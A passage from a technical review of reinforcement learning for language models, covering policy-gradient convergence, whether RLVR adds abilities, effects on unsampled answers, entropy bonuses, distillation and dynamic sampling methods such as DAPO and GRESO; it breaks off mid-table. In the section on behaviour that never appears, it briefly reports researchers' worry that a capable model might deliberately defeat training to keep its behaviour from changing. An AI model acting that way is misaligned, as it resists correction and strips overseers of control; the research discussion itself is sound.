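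More recent work studies how much reward the policy loses before it converges. This loss, called regret, is the total reward from always taking the best action minus the total the policy receives. *Does Stochastic Gradient really succeed for bandits?* (Baudry, Johnson and colleagues, 2025) finds that, with two actions, regret grows only logarithmically with the number of steps if the step size is below a threshold proportional to the gap between the two average rewards. Above that threshold, regret can grow much faster, as a power of the number of steps. With more actions, the step size also has to shrink in inverse proportion to their number.

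A harder case has two good actions with nearly equal rewards and many bad ones. *A Diffusion Analysis of Policy Gradient for Stochastic Bandits* (Lattimore, 2026) shows that both good actions gain probability as the bad ones fade, but rarely at the same rate. Unless the step size is about the square of the gap between their rewards or smaller, the policy effectively settles on one of them at random. If it settles on the second-best action, it can keep losing reward for the rest of a very long run. This analysis treats training as a continuous process, but *A Lyapunov Analysis of Softmax Policy Gradient for Stochastic Bandits* (Lattimore, 2026) proves a similar upper limit on regret for discrete steps, again with a very small step size.

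These results mostly assume a separate logit for every action. *Rethinking the Global Convergence of Softmax Policy Gradient with Linear Function Approximation* (2025) extends the convergence proof to logits computed as weighted sums of features with shared weights, if the features meet certain conditions, but this model is still far simpler than a neural network. For a language model, the practical difficulty is how long convergence takes. Mei and colleagues construct a problem in which the policy stays near the second-best reward for a period inversely proportional to the best action's initial probability. If training ends before that period does, a guarantee of eventual convergence is little help.

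### New abilities or sharper old ones

Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) gives a language model new abilities or only makes it more likely to produce answers it could already produce. A softmax policy gives every response some probability, so a "new" answer can only be one that was previously too rare to observe. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) proposes a test using pass@k for large $k$. If training raises pass@1 but not large-$k$ performance, it has mainly moved probability among solutions the model could already find. If the model solves problems it previously failed to solve in the same number of attempts, training has extended the range of problems it can solve.

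By this test, standard training often only sharpens existing abilities. Yue and colleagues (2025) found that it frequently improved pass@1 but left large-$k$ performance unchanged or worse. *AGPO* (2026) treats this as the general rule, arguing that training amplifies correct solutions the model already had and loses some of them. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion after finding that training changed the model's outputs but not its internal representations of arithmetic errors.

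Average pass@256 can also fall when each problem has only one correct answer, so the model has no alternative solutions to lose. Suppose a model solves each of two problems 5% of the time, and training changes its success rates to 100% on one and 0.1% on the other. Average pass@1 rises from 5% to 50%, but average pass@256 falls from almost 100% to 61%. *F-GRPO* confirmed that large-$k$ performance can fall in this way, using a maze task with one accepted solution per maze.

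*Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) attributes the fall to continued training on problems the model can already solve. When the researchers trained only on problems the original model had failed in all eight attempts, pass@256 rose above the original model's level on both benchmarks they tested. Training on easier problems could lower pass@256, and it fell further when the model already solved those problems more often.

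They also found that some problems the original model had failed 256 times became solvable during training. But a model with a 0.1% chance of solving a problem fails 256 times in a row 77% of the time, so it would solve some of these problems in a second test even without training. The rise in overall pass@256 is better evidence that training expanded the range of problems the model can solve, because it doesn't depend on selecting problems the original model had failed.

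*Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) reports 13 internal features whose link to reasoning was statistically indistinguishable from zero early in training but clearly positive by the end. The paper argues that training built these features from scratch, but the early links may have existed and been too weak to detect. The result is compatible with *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind*, because the two papers measured different things inside the network.

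Training settings can determine whether a model ends up able to solve more problems or fewer. In *F-GRPO*'s experiments, training the same initial model with the same algorithm raised pass@256 with groups of two and lowered it with groups of eight. Standard training often makes a model more reliable at what it can already do, but the gains from training on hard problems suggest that the method is not limited to this.

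### Behaviour that never appears

Training cannot reward a correct answer or penalise an unwanted behaviour that never appears in its samples. Suppose a model does something harmful once in ten million responses. A training run with 5.3 million responses has a 59% chance of containing no examples of it, but a billion responses to users would contain about a hundred examples.

The opposite case is a model that always behaves in an unwanted way. Training may then produce many examples of that behaviour but none of the alternative it should reinforce.

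In a post on the LessWrong forum, Brown, Kirch and colleagues describe five conditions for reinforcement learning to correct a behaviour directly. Training has to include situations that could trigger the behaviour, and the model has to act differently in them at least occasionally. The difference has to change the reward, the algorithm has to turn that change into an update, and the update has to generalise to other situations. If any condition fails, the behaviour can persist. Ordinary flaws in training can cause such a failure, but some researchers worry that a capable model might also cause one deliberately to keep training from changing its behaviour.

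## What can change an action that was never sampled

In the four-answer example, every answer has its own logit, so sampling B can affect D's probability only through the softmax. A real language model computes all its responses with the same parameters, so an update on one response can also change the logits of others. Developers also add terms to the training objective that act directly on actions the model did not sample. Each of these influences can raise or lower D's probability, but only some reflect evidence that D is right.

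### Shared parameters

A training step on response $y$ moves the parameters along $y$'s score, written $g(y)$ here. To first order, the effect on any other response $y'$, to the same prompt or a different one, is

$$\Delta \log \pi_\theta(y') \approx \eta\,\mathrm{Adv}\,\langle g(y'),\, g(y)\rangle$$

The angle brackets denote the inner product, which multiplies the matching entries of the two scores and adds the results. If it is positive, rewarding $y$ makes $y'$ more likely and penalising $y$ makes $y'$ less likely. With independent logits, the inner product for B and D is 0.148, which is the coupling term from the REINFORCE update.

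Suppose B and D both begin by drawing a diagram, and one parameter, initially zero, is added to both logits. The parameter adds an entry of 1 − 0.31 = 0.69 to each action's score, so the inner product of the two scores rises by 0.69², to 0.624. Rewarding B now helps D about four times as much. The table shows the effect of one GRPO step on the group A, A, B, A, with a step size of 0.1.

| Answer | Before | After, independent logits | After, B and D share a parameter |
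|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 58.16% | 57.33% |
| B | 30% | 31.71% | 32.64% |
| C | 9% | 9.111% | 8.981% |
| D | 1% | 1.012% | 1.042% |

With independent logits, C and D grow by the same factor. The shared parameter favours D, which is the correct answer in this case. But the numbers would be the same if D were wrong, and if B shared the parameter with C instead, C would gain. An answer in the group that started with a diagram did well, but that may not apply to D, and the update favours D only because of how the network is structured. Yu and colleagues also conclude that, in neural networks generally, an unsampled response changes only through the alignment of its gradient with those of sampled responses, and that none of this change reflects its own reward.

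*Learning Dynamics in RL Post-Training for Language Models* (2026) gives a version of the formula for individual tokens. It splits each inner product into two parts, one of which depends on how similarly the network represents two contexts. This part comes from the network's last layer, which turns an internal vector $\phi(s)$ for context $s$ into logits. If the model samples token $u$ in context $s$, the update to that layer changes the logit of token $v$ in another context $s'$ by

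$$\Delta z_v(s') = \eta\,\mathrm{Adv}\,\langle \phi(s'), \phi(s)\rangle\,\big([v = u] - \pi(v \mid s)\big)$$

This is the softmax update from context $s$, multiplied by the similarity of the two contexts. So rewarding the word "check" in one solution also raises its logit in similar contexts that weren't in the batch.

A response can thus become likely because training rewarded its parts in other responses. Suppose a solution has three steps, each with a probability of 0.1 once the model has written the earlier ones. The whole solution has a probability of 0.001. If rewards on other problems raise each step's probability to 0.5, the solution's probability rises to 0.125, even if the model has never sampled it. A group of 16 responses would then contain it about 88% of the time, and the checker could grade it directly.

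### How far rewards spread between problems

This kind of transfer requires the scores of good responses to different problems to point in similar directions. *TraPO* (2025), a method for training partly on questions without known answers, assumes that they do. *Wrong the Same Way* (Li, Pandey and Chen, 2026) measured the alignment in a network of about 100,000 parameters, small enough to compute the probability of every possible answer. The network solved 64 single-digit multiplication problems. The scores of correct answers to different problems had an average alignment of only 0.03 on a scale from −1 to 1. Multiplication problems may have less in common than proofs do, so the alignment could be higher for mathematical reasoning.

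The same experiment shows how rewards on some problems can override the reward on another. For each problem, the checker accepted the correct answer and one wrong answer. In some runs the wrong answer was different for every problem, and in others it was the same for all 64. The shared wrong answer had an alignment of 0.29 across problems. At the start, about 13% of the answers the checker would accept were wrong. GRPO with groups of eight lowered this share by 10 percentage points when each problem had its own wrong answer, and raised it by 66 points when all the problems shared one.

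Li and colleagues trace the difference to the cross-problem terms in the formula. When the checker accepts a wrong answer on only one problem, that answer is penalised on the other 63 whenever the model produces it. Those penalties also lower its probability on the one problem where it would be rewarded. In runs with exact gradients, when each problem had its own copy of the network, the change in the wrong answer's probability almost stopped depending on how many problems shared the error. The direction of the change was less robust, because at high learning rates even wrong answers accepted on only one problem gained probability.

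Spillover can also reverse the effect of an action's own advantage. *Gradient Coupling* (2025) models spillover by adding a fraction of one sample's advantage to another's. If the fraction is 0.5, an action with an advantage of −0.3 that resembles one with an advantage of +1 ends up with +0.2, so it becomes more likely instead of less. An unsampled action has no advantage of its own to offset the spillover.

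### The reflection that appeared in DAPO

*DAPO* reports a possible example of unsampled behaviour emerging. Early in training, the model almost never checked or reflected on its earlier reasoning. Later it clearly did, in one case interrupting a geometry solution to rethink an angle between two planes. *DAPO* describes this as a new mode of reasoning that was absent at first.

The paper's evidence is a pair of example responses, without counts of how often reflection occurred at each stage. Each round of training drew 8,192 responses. If one in a thousand included some reflection, a round would contain about eight examples, and someone reading a few dozen responses would probably see none. Ordinary rewards for those eight could explain the growth in reflection. The paper suggests this elsewhere when it describes complex behaviours being "sampled and gradually reinforced" as responses become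 longer.

Shared parameters could also have contributed, for example if rewards for careful solutions made phrases such as "let's rethink" more likely in other contexts. To separate the two explanations, researchers could leave every sampled response that contains reflection out of the updates. If reflection still became common, direct rewards could not be the cause. In the published examples, reflection went from rare to noticeable, which is compatible with either explanation.

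### Where penalties send probability

A penalty on a sampled action mostly benefits actions that were already likely, as the REINFORCE example showed. When the penalised action is unlikely, some unsampled actions can lose more probability than it does. Suppose D were wrong and the model sampled it, with an advantage of −0.31 and a step size of 0.1. D would lose 0.04 percentage points, B would lose 0.14 and C 0.10, and A would gain all 0.28. A is twice as likely as B, so its logit rises twice as much, and A's probability increases while that of every other answer falls.

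Researchers call this the squeezing effect. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) finds that the other responses lose more probability when the penalised response is less likely. In the example, B would lose only half as much if training penalised C instead of D. Training on the model's own samples limits the damage, because the model rarely samples unlikely answers. The risk is greater when developers train on a fixed set of rejected responses, some of which the model would almost never write.

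GRPO's advantages sum to zero within each group of sampled responses. This prevents squeezing on the first step if each whole response has its own independent logit, but it does not prevent squeezing in token contexts that occur only in incorrect responses.

*Beyond the Sampled Token* measured how probability shifts among the most likely tokens during training. With GRPO, the top token's average log-probability rose almost to 0 (a probability of 1). The second token's fell below −8 and the third's below −10, so their typical probabilities were under 0.04% and 0.005%. Training only on correct responses sped up this concentration, while training only on incorrect ones slowed it but did not stop it. The runs with only incorrect responses contained no rewarded samples, so their continued concentration supports the squeezing explanation.

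Penalties still preserve alternatives better than rewards do. The table gives the paper's average results on six mathematics benchmarks for Qwen2.5-Math-7B.

| Training | pass@1 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 25.8% | 76.4% |
| GRPO | 41.7% | 76.1% |
| Correct responses only | 39.5% | 72.5% |
| Incorrect responses only | 39.5% | 80.3% |
| GRPO with an entropy bonus | 39.8% | 78.1% |
| CaSP | 43.4% | 80.5% |

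CaSP, the paper's own method, changes GRPO at the 20% of positions where the model is least certain. In a correct response, it divides 1% of the reinforcement among the three most likely tokens. In an incorrect one, it increases the penalty by 10% if the sampled token was the model's top choice. Unsampled tokens among the top three thus receive direct reinforcement, but CaSP selects them by probability, without evidence that they lead to correct answers. An unsampled token outside the top three receives no direct reinforcement, even if it is a good choice.

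Huo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SPS*, counter squeezing by alternating GRPO with phases in which the model learns to reproduce a selection of its own earlier responses, favouring unlikely ones. Many of these responses are incorrect, so the phases restore variety without regard to reward. On one set of competition problems, a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained this way reached a pass@128 of 63.3%, 10 percentage points higher than with GRPO alone. They also found that pass@128 did not rise steadily during ordinary GRPO training. They attribute this to squeezing, although repeated rewards for common answers could produce the same pattern.

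The effect of a penalty also depends on how confident the model is at the penalised position. In *Where Hindsight Credit Can Reside*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained a model only on tokens from incorrect responses. Training converged about 1.5 times as fast and led to higher accuracy when they penalised tokens at uncertain positions rather than confident ones. One plausible reason is that an uncertain position has several reasonable alternatives to receive the freed probability.

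### Entropy bonuses

An entropy bonus rewards the policy for keeping its probability spread out. Developers add $\beta H$ to the objective, where $H = -\sum_a \pi(a)\log\pi(a)$ is the entropy and $\beta$ sets the strength of the bonus. The model has already computed a probability for every token in the vocabulary, so a program can calculate the bonus exactly, without sampling. Its slope with respect to a logit is

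$$\frac{\partial H}{\partial z_a} = -\pi(a)\,\big(\log \pi(a) + H\big)$$

In the four-answer example, the slopes are −0.252 for A, +0.082 for B, +0.133 for C and +0.037 for D. The bonus raises D whether or not the model has sampled it, even after a unanimous group. But the formula does not include the rewards, and the wrong answer C gains the most.

The bonus can still help once there is evidence about D's reward. If every reward were known, the best policy under the combined objective would give each action a probability proportional to $e^{r(a)/\beta}$. Equally good answers would then be equally likely, whereas the reward alone allows B's probability to grow at D's expense. With $\beta = 0.2$, B and D would each have a probability of 49.7%. But in a large vocabulary, with two correct actions among 100,000, the same bonus would leave those two a combined probability of only 0.3%. A smaller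 $\beta$ would prevent this but would also protect D less.

Bolland, Lambrechts and Ernst (2024), in *Behind the Myth of Exploration in Policy Gradients*, describe this as a trade-off between making the objective easy to optimise and ensuring that it still favours the right policy. They illustrate it with a simulated car that starts on the higher of two valley floors and must cross a peak to reach the lower one, where it earns more reward. With a small bonus, training could still get stuck at a poor solution. A large bonus prevented this, but the policy that maximised the objective was no longer close to the one with the highest reward. A medium-sized bonus for visiting varied positions avoided both problems, though calculating it required estimates of how often the car visited each position.

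*Beyond the Sampled Token* shows the drawback of an entropy bonus in a small task with 64 possible sequences, six of them correct. GRPO without the bonus converged on one correct sequence. With the bonus, the policy kept using all six, but only 48% of its responses were correct. In experiments with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the bonus raised pass@256 but lowered pass@1. For a 32-billion-parameter model, it lowered both pass@1 and pass@128.

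### A learned value for every action

The policy gradient can also take a form that includes every action, as Garg, Tosatto and colleagues (2022), in *An Alternate Policy Gradient Estimator for Softmax Policies*, explain:

$$\nabla_\theta J = \sum_s \nu(s) \sum_a q(s,a)\,\nabla_\theta \pi_\theta(a \mid s)$$

Here $\nu(s)$ measures how often the policy reaches situation $s$, and $q(s,a)$ is the average reward that follows if it takes action $a$ there. REINFORCE estimates both sums from samples. Two other methods, expected policy gradients and mean actor-critic, sample the situations but compute the inner sum over all the actions, using a learned estimate $\hat q$ for each one. The slope for an action's logit is then

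$$\pi(a)\,\Big(\hat q(a) - \sum_b \pi(b)\,\hat q(b)\Big)$$

If the estimates for all four answers are correct, D's slope is the exact value, 0.0069, even if the batch contains no D. If the value model's estimate for D is 0.2 instead of 1, the slope is −0.001, so D's logit falls. D's logit rises only if its estimate is above the policy's average.

These estimates can contain evidence about D from earlier batches in which the model sampled it. If D has never appeared, the value model can only extrapolate from answers that seem similar. Its errors can also last, because underrating D makes D rarer, which leaves fewer samples to correct them.

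For a language model, the method needs a value for every token in a vocabulary that can exceed 100,000 tokens. It also relies on differences between the values of tokens in the same context, and critics for language models have been weak at estimating the value of individual steps.

Garg and colleagues' estimator addresses a different problem, a policy that has become almost certain of a poor action. It updates only the sampled action's logit, adding $\eta\,(R - b)$. REINFORCE also changes the other logits, but those changes average to zero when the baseline $b$ equals the expected reward. With independent logits, GRPO's first step has the same form as this estimator's update, except that it divides by $\sigma$. Neither update squeezes the unsampled actions, because neither changes their logits.

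The alternate estimator differs most from REINFORCE when one action dominates. Suppose A has a probability of 99.9% and earns 0, while the baseline is still 0.31. REINFORCE lowers A's logit by 0.00031 times the step size, and the alternate estimator lowers it by 0.31 times the step size, a thousand times as much. The larger change makes the other actions more likely to be sampled, but it contains no information about which of them is good. It also requires the baseline to be too high or the reward to be noisy. If a checker always gives A a 0, the estimator stops making updates once the baseline has fallen to 0.

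### A teacher that scores every token

In on-policy distillation, the model being trained (the student) writes a response, and a stronger model (the teacher) computes probabilities for the next token at each position. Training then moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's, including for tokens the student did not sample.

Training can measure the difference between the two distributions with either form of KL divergence. Reverse KL averages the log-ratio of the two probabilities under the student's distribution, and forward KL averages it under the teacher's. If $q$ is now the teacher's distribution, one step changes the student's logit for token $v$ by

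$$\Delta z_v = \eta\,\pi(v)\left(\log\frac{q(v)}{\pi(v)} + \mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,q)\right) \quad \text{for reverse KL}$$

$$\Delta z_v = \eta\,\big(q(v) - \pi(v)\big) \quad \text{for forward KL}$$

Suppose the four answers are four possible next tokens and the step size is 1.

| Token | Student | Teacher | Change, reverse KL | Change, forward KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 10% | −0.512 | −0.50 |
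| B | 30% | 50% | +0.435 | +0.20 |
| C | 9% | 5% | +0.032 | −0.04 |
| D | 1% | 35% | +0.045 | +0.34 |

Both forms raise D without sampling it, and by much more than the exact reward gradient of 0.0069. Forward KL has by far the larger effect because it does not multiply the change by the student's low probability for D. Some programs save computation by comparing the two models only on the token the student sampled. The method then works like REINFORCE with a separate reward for each token, and the step uses no information from the teacher about D.

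The teacher's preference for D may reflect rewards for similar answers in the teacher's own training, or it may be a mistake. The preference is not itself a reward, so training would raise the probability of C just as readily if the teacher preferred C, unless developers also checked the student's final answers.

The teacher scores only contexts that the student reaches. If a good solution first differs from a sampled response at the fifty-first token, the teacher's scores can raise the probability of the good token there, but the teacher does not score the tokens after it until the student samples it. Suppose the good token has a probability of 0.1% in that context. Sixteen draws from that context would have a 1.6% chance of including it. If the teacher's scores raised its probability to 20%, that chance would be 97%, and the teacher could then score the tokens that follow.

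## Dynamic sampling: replacing groups that agree

When every response in a group gets the same reward, the group gives GRPO no reward-driven update. A training program can detect this only after the model has generated all the responses and the checker has graded them. Dynamic sampling, which *DAPO* introduced, discards these groups and draws new prompts until the batch contains only groups with mixed rewards. More groups then contribute a reward signal to each update, but the model gets no extra attempts at the prompts it failed.

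### The filtering loop

One training step of DAPO's algorithm runs as follows:

1. Draw a batch of prompts from the training set.
2. Copy the current policy and sample $G$ responses to each prompt from the copy.
3. Grade every response.
4. Discard each group in which all the responses are correct or none are, and add the other groups to a buffer.
5. If the buffer holds fewer than $N$ groups, go back to step 1 for new prompts.
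6. Otherwise, compute the advantages within each group and update the policy with PPO's clipped objective, using the raised upper limit.

The policy does not change while the loop repeats, so all the groups in the buffer come from the same policy. A discarded prompt stays in the training set and may come up again on a later pass. If no prompt ever produced a mixed group, the loop would never reach step 6, so a program needs a limit on the number of rounds.

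The filter counts correct answers and ignores other differences in reward. DAPO also penalises very long responses, so a group of sixteen wrong responses can earn different rewards. The filter still discards the group, along with the update that would have favoured the shorter wrong answers.

### A batch with numbers

DAPO used batches of 512 prompts with 16 responses each. If 40% of the groups are mixed, only about 205 of the 512 contribute to the update, but an ordinary GRPO program still divides the total by 512. The average update is therefore 40% as large as it would be if every group were mixed. It is also about $\sqrt{512/205} \approx 1.6$ times as noisy relative to its size, because it averages over fewer useful groups.

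Filling the batch with 512 mixed groups takes 512/0.4 = 1,280 prompts on average, 768 more than before. If the program draws 512 prompts at a time, two rounds yield about 410 mixed groups and a third brings the total to about 614. The model therefore generates 24,576 responses, and about 100 mixed groups are left over. The number of responses needed rises as training succeeds. In *Act Only When It Pays*, Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2025) found that only about 20% of groups were mixed late in a GRPO run with a 7-billion-parameter model. At that rate, dynamic sampling needs about five times as many responses as ordinary GRPO for each update.

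Dynamic sampling and ordinary GRPO produce the same number of mixed groups per response. Both would get 512 mixed groups from 1,280 prompts, but ordinary GRPO would spread them over two and a half updates instead of one. With a fixed step size, those smaller updates would move the policy about as far in total as the single full update. DAPO used the AdamW optimiser, which largely cancels a steady reduction in gradient size, so the main benefit should be less noise in each update. Comparing the two methods after the same number of updates favours dynamic sampling, because each of its updates uses more responses.

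### DAPO's two comparisons

*DAPO* trained Qwen2.5-32B, an open model with 32 billion parameters, and added its changes to GRPO one after another.

| Training method | Accuracy on AIME 2024 |
|---|---|
| GRPO | 30% |
| + ignoring responses cut off at the length limit | 36% |
| + raised upper clipping limit | 38% |
| + gradual penalty for long responses | 41% |
| + equal weight for every token | 42% |
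| + dynamic sampling | 50% |

Dynamic sampling was added last and brought the largest gain, 8 percentage points. The system already had all the other changes by then, and adding them in a different order might have made the gain from dynamic sampling larger or smaller. For example, the raised clipping limit keeps responses more varied, which could itself make mixed groups more common. On a competition with 30 problems, 8 points is between two and three problems, and the table gives only one figure for each method, without showing how much results would vary between repeated runs.

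In a separate experiment, *DAPO* compared training with and without dynamic sampling in a baseline setting. The run with dynamic sampling generated more responses but reached the same performance in fewer steps and less time. This is evidence that dynamic sampling speeds up training, but not that it improves final accuracy.

The time saved depends on how much of the hardware is idle during generation. If a system waits for the longest response in each batch, generating responses to extra prompts in the same batch adds little time, but each further round of the loop adds another wait for its longest response. If the hardware is already busy, the extra responses add more time.

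### Smaller gains in later work

Zheng and colleagues also found that dynamic sampling improved GRPO's average accuracy, though it required much more generation. *Klear-Reasoner* (2025) reports more stable training after removing groups with zero advantage. But several later comparisons found little or no gain in accuracy.

*Reinforce-Ada* (Xiong, Ye and colleagues, 2025) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for 600 steps with groups of four. Average accuracy on its mathematics benchmarks was 45.3% with GRPO and 45.9% with DAPO. GRPO with groups of eight reached 46.1%, so doubling the group size worked at least as well as DAPO. *Follow the Mixed Groups* (2026) tested the filter as a control for its own way of choosing prompts. The control drew candidate prompts uniformly, kept mixed groups before any others, and averaged 45.4, against 45.2 for GRPO.

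*Cost-Aware Learning* (2026) found a slight loss. It trained another 1.5-billion-parameter model on DAPO's own dataset, and average accuracy was 71.2% with GRPO and 70.6% with filtering and refilling. The paper also tested a way to fill batches without generating anything extra. It chooses among the existing responses with probability proportional to

$$\frac{|\mathrm{Adv}|}{\sqrt{\text{length}}}$$

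where the length includes the prompt. This never selects a response with zero advantage, and the program reweights the selected responses to correct for the uneven sampling. Accuracy rose to 74.0%, and the run matched GRPO's best AIME accuracy with 28% fewer tokens in its updates. Combined with filtering and refilling, however, the same selection rule gave 69.8%, and a slightly more uniform version gave 72.5%. Swings of this size between similar methods suggest that a difference of half a point means little.

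*MR-IQA-2* (2026), a paper on training models to judge image quality, compared GRPO with DAPO. About 16% of GRPO's groups were unanimous. Switching to DAPO removed them all but raised the two correlation measures by only 0.006 and 0.008. It required 1.87 times as many responses and increased the time per pass through the data from 0.81 to 1.13 hours. Replacing only the unanimous groups should have taken about 1.19 times as many responses, so the program may have been drawing whole extra batches to replace a few groups. The researchers kept GRPO because they decided the extra sampling was impractical for larger models.

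The longer and larger DAPO run may have benefited more from dynamic sampling. Its share of all-correct groups kept rising during training, so without dynamic sampling, fewer and fewer groups in each batch would have contributed to the gradient. The later results still make it unlikely that dynamic sampling generally adds 8 points.

### Sampling the same prompt for longer

The alternative to replacing a failed prompt is to keep sampling it until the results differ. Xu and Ding (2025), in *Single-stream Policy Optimization*, give the cost of doing this one response at a time. If the model solves the prompt with probability $p$, the average number of draws until both a correct and an incorrect response have appeared is

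$$\frac{1}{p(1-p)} - 1$$

To see why, consider the first draw. If it is correct, which happens with probability $p$, the wait for an incorrect one averages $1/(1-p)$ further draws. If it is incorrect, the wait for a correct one averages $1/p$. The total is

$$1 + \frac{p}{1-p} + \frac{1-p}{p} = \frac{1}{p(1-p)} - 1$$

This is 3 draws at a success rate of 50%, about 10 at 10%, and about 100 at 1%. The formula is symmetric, so finding one failure on a prompt that the model solves 99% of the time also takes about 100 draws.

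Some papers attribute this procedure to DAPO, whose algorithm instead returns to the training set for new prompts. Xu and Ding write that DAPO continues to generate responses until the advantages are not all zero. *Where Groups Split* (Ellison, Ruiz and colleagues, 2026) uses a baseline called the DAPO rule, which discards a unanimous group and samples the same prompt again, up to a limit. The baseline's measured gain, from 37.7% to 38.5% on mathematics with a 1.7-billion-parameter model, is therefore not evidence about DAPO's method.

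Xiong and colleagues' method, Reinforce-Ada, keeps sampling the same prompt. In its balanced version, the model responds to each prompt in rounds until the prompt has enough correct and enough incorrect responses. The experiments limited this to 32 responses per prompt. The program then selected four of them for the update, two correct and two incorrect if possible, so the update took no more computation than in GRPO with groups of four.

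The extra samples can include correct answers that a small group misses. At a success rate of 10%, four samples contain a correct answer 34% of the time and 32 samples contain one 97% of the time. At 1%, the figures are 4% and 28%. On the training problems that Xiong and colleagues examined, their untrained 1.5-billion-parameter model had a pass@1 of 26.5% and a pass@256 of 81.3%, so more sampling could produce correct answers to many of the prompts it usually failed.

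With that model, the balanced version reached an average accuracy of 47.6%, compared with 46.1% for GRPO with groups of eight and 47.3% with groups of 16. Groups of eight are the fairest comparison because the balanced version generated roughly as many responses per prompt as GRPO with groups of eight to ten. On three other models, the balanced version beat GRPO with groups of four by 1.1 to 1.3 points, but it also generated more responses. A training step took 2.8 times as long as GRPO's on the 1.5-billion-parameter model and 1.6 times as long on a 7-billion-parameter one. Step time rose again late in training because the model had become so accurate that the program needed many draws to find a failure.

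Selecting equal numbers of correct and incorrect responses also affects unsampled answers. Suppose that 20 draws give 2 correct responses and 18 incorrect ones, and that the program keeps two of each. It computes the baseline from all 20 draws and gets 0.1, so the four advantages are +0.9, +0.9, −0.1 and −0.1. They sum to 1.6, whereas GRPO's would sum to 0. With independent logits, this positive sum lowers the logits of answers outside the update in proportion to their probabilities, as a reward does in REINFORCE.

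Sampling until the results differ is easier than sampling until a particular action appears. The four-answer prompt has a success rate of 31%, so it takes 3.7 draws on average to get both a success and a failure. The success is nearly always B, and the rare correct answer D appears in fewer than 4% of cases.

### Refilling the batch continuously

*Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI, describes a more efficient way to replace prompts. The training program removes groups whose rewards are all identical, which the report calls zero-gradient filtering, and keeps the batch full with a method it calls active sampling. Some machines generate responses continuously and put the finished groups in a queue. Others take groups from the queue, drop those with identical rewards, and update the policy once they have enough groups with differing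 rewards. According to the report, DAPO's method generated three times as many prompts as each batch needed, to be reasonably sure of filling it. Active sampling stops collecting when the batch is full.

Avoiding surplus responses matters because generation uses most of the computation. Responses from Olmo 3's reasoning models averaged more than 10,000 tokens. The 32-billion-parameter model used 20 groups of machines for generation and 8 for updates, and the update machines still spent 75% of their time waiting for data. The report estimates that generation used about 5 times as much computation as updates for this model, and about 14 times as much for the 7-billion-parameter model.

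In a test on mathematics, active sampling kept every batch full of mixed groups, while the useful share of batches without it shrank. Active sampling also greatly reduced fluctuations in the training loss. The report gives no accuracy figure, so the test supports the claim that training was steadier, but it doesn't show that the final model was better.

Developers can also remove some prompts before training. For the 7-billion-parameter reasoning model, the Olmo 3 developers sampled eight responses to each prompt and dropped prompts the model solved more than 62.5% of the time. Such a filter becomes outdated as the policy improves. For the 32-billion-parameter run, they reused the smaller model's filtered data and relied on active sampling to remove the remaining unanimous groups.

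Wang and colleagues describe SRPO, which drops prompts whose responses are all correct but keeps those whose responses are all incorrect, because an improved policy may solve some of them on a later pass.

### Predicting agreement before generation

A program could avoid generating unanimous groups if it could predict which prompts would produce them. Zheng and colleagues found that a prompt's history predicts this well. In their GRPO run, more than 90% of the prompts that produced unanimous groups in one pass had also done so in an earlier pass. But about 20% of previously unanimous prompts later produced mixed groups, so removing them permanently would discard useful data.

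Their method, GRESO, skips prompts at random according to this history. If a prompt's last $z$ groups were all unanimous, the program skips it with probability

$$1 - p_e^{\,z}$$

where $p_e$ is an adjustable number between 0 and 1. With $p_e = 0.5$, the program skips a prompt half the time after one unanimous group and 87.5% of the time after three in a row. GRESO keeps separate values of $p_e$ for prompts that the model always solves and prompts that it always fails. It adjusts them during training so that about 25% of the groups it generates are unanimous, with twice as many failures as successes.

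GRESO also sizes each extra draw by the number of mixed groups still needed, instead of always drawing a full batch. If the batch needs 100 more mixed groups and 60% of recent groups were unanimous, the program draws 1.25 × 100/0.4, or about 313 prompts, where 1.25 is a safety margin.

The table compares GRESO with dynamic sampling on DAPO's dataset combined with an older set of mathematics problems. The hours are for 1,000 training steps, and the other figures are for each run's best checkpoint.

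| Model | Method | Responses | Hours | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Dynamic sampling | 7.6 million | 52.6 | 48.4% |
| | GRESO | 3.3 million | 37.9 | 48.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | Dynamic sampling | 2.4 million | 101.9 | 61.0% |
| | GRESO | 1.6 million | 72.7 | 60.5% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Dynamic sampling | 13.1 million | 178.0 | 57.8% |
| | GRESO | 6.3 million | 88.3 | 57.5% |

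GRESO cut total training time by 28% to 50% compared with dynamic sampling, with almost no change in accuracy. Dynamic sampling itself uses more compute per step than ordinary GRPO. The savings also depend on repeated passes through the data, because a prompt has no history on the first pass. A run with fewer than two passes, like DeepSeek-R1-Zero's, would have given GRESO little history to use.

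*Difficulty-Estimated Policy Optimization* (2026) replaces the fixed rule with an estimator, updated during training, that predicts the policy's success rate on each candidate prompt. The policy responds only to prompts with intermediate predicted success rates.

Ellison and colleagues make their predictions before the main run. They train a temporary copy of the model on 512 prompts, which stands in for the policy later in training. They then sample four responses to every prompt in the dataset from both the original model and the copy. Their method, Aperture, scores each prompt by multiplying the chance that the copy's group would be mixed by the drop, from the original model to the copy, in the chance that a group is all wrong. With groups of eight, a prompt whose success rate rises from 5% to 20% scores 0.41. A prompt that goes from 55% to 92% scores only 0.001, because its groups were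 already very unlikely to be all wrong. The main run draws high-scoring prompts more often but can still draw any prompt.

For mathematics, this preparation took 14.7% as many responses as the main run. With a 1.7-billion-parameter model, it raised the share of mixed groups from 46% to 61% and accuracy from 37.7% to 39.5%. The main run matched the best accuracy of ordinary GRPO after 68.5% of its training. Including the preparation brings the total to about 83% of a full ordinary run, which reduces the saving from about 32% to about 17%.

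### How filtering changes the weight of prompts

Filtering changes which prompts fill the batch, but a prompt's share of the batch is different from its influence on the policy. Suppose a training set has equal numbers of prompts with success rates of 1%, 10% and 50%, and the model samples groups of eight. The last two columns show how much larger each prompt's average contribution to an update is than under ordinary GRPO.

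| Success rate | Chance of a mixed group | Share of batch after filtering | Increase from replacing the prompt | Increase from resampling it until mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
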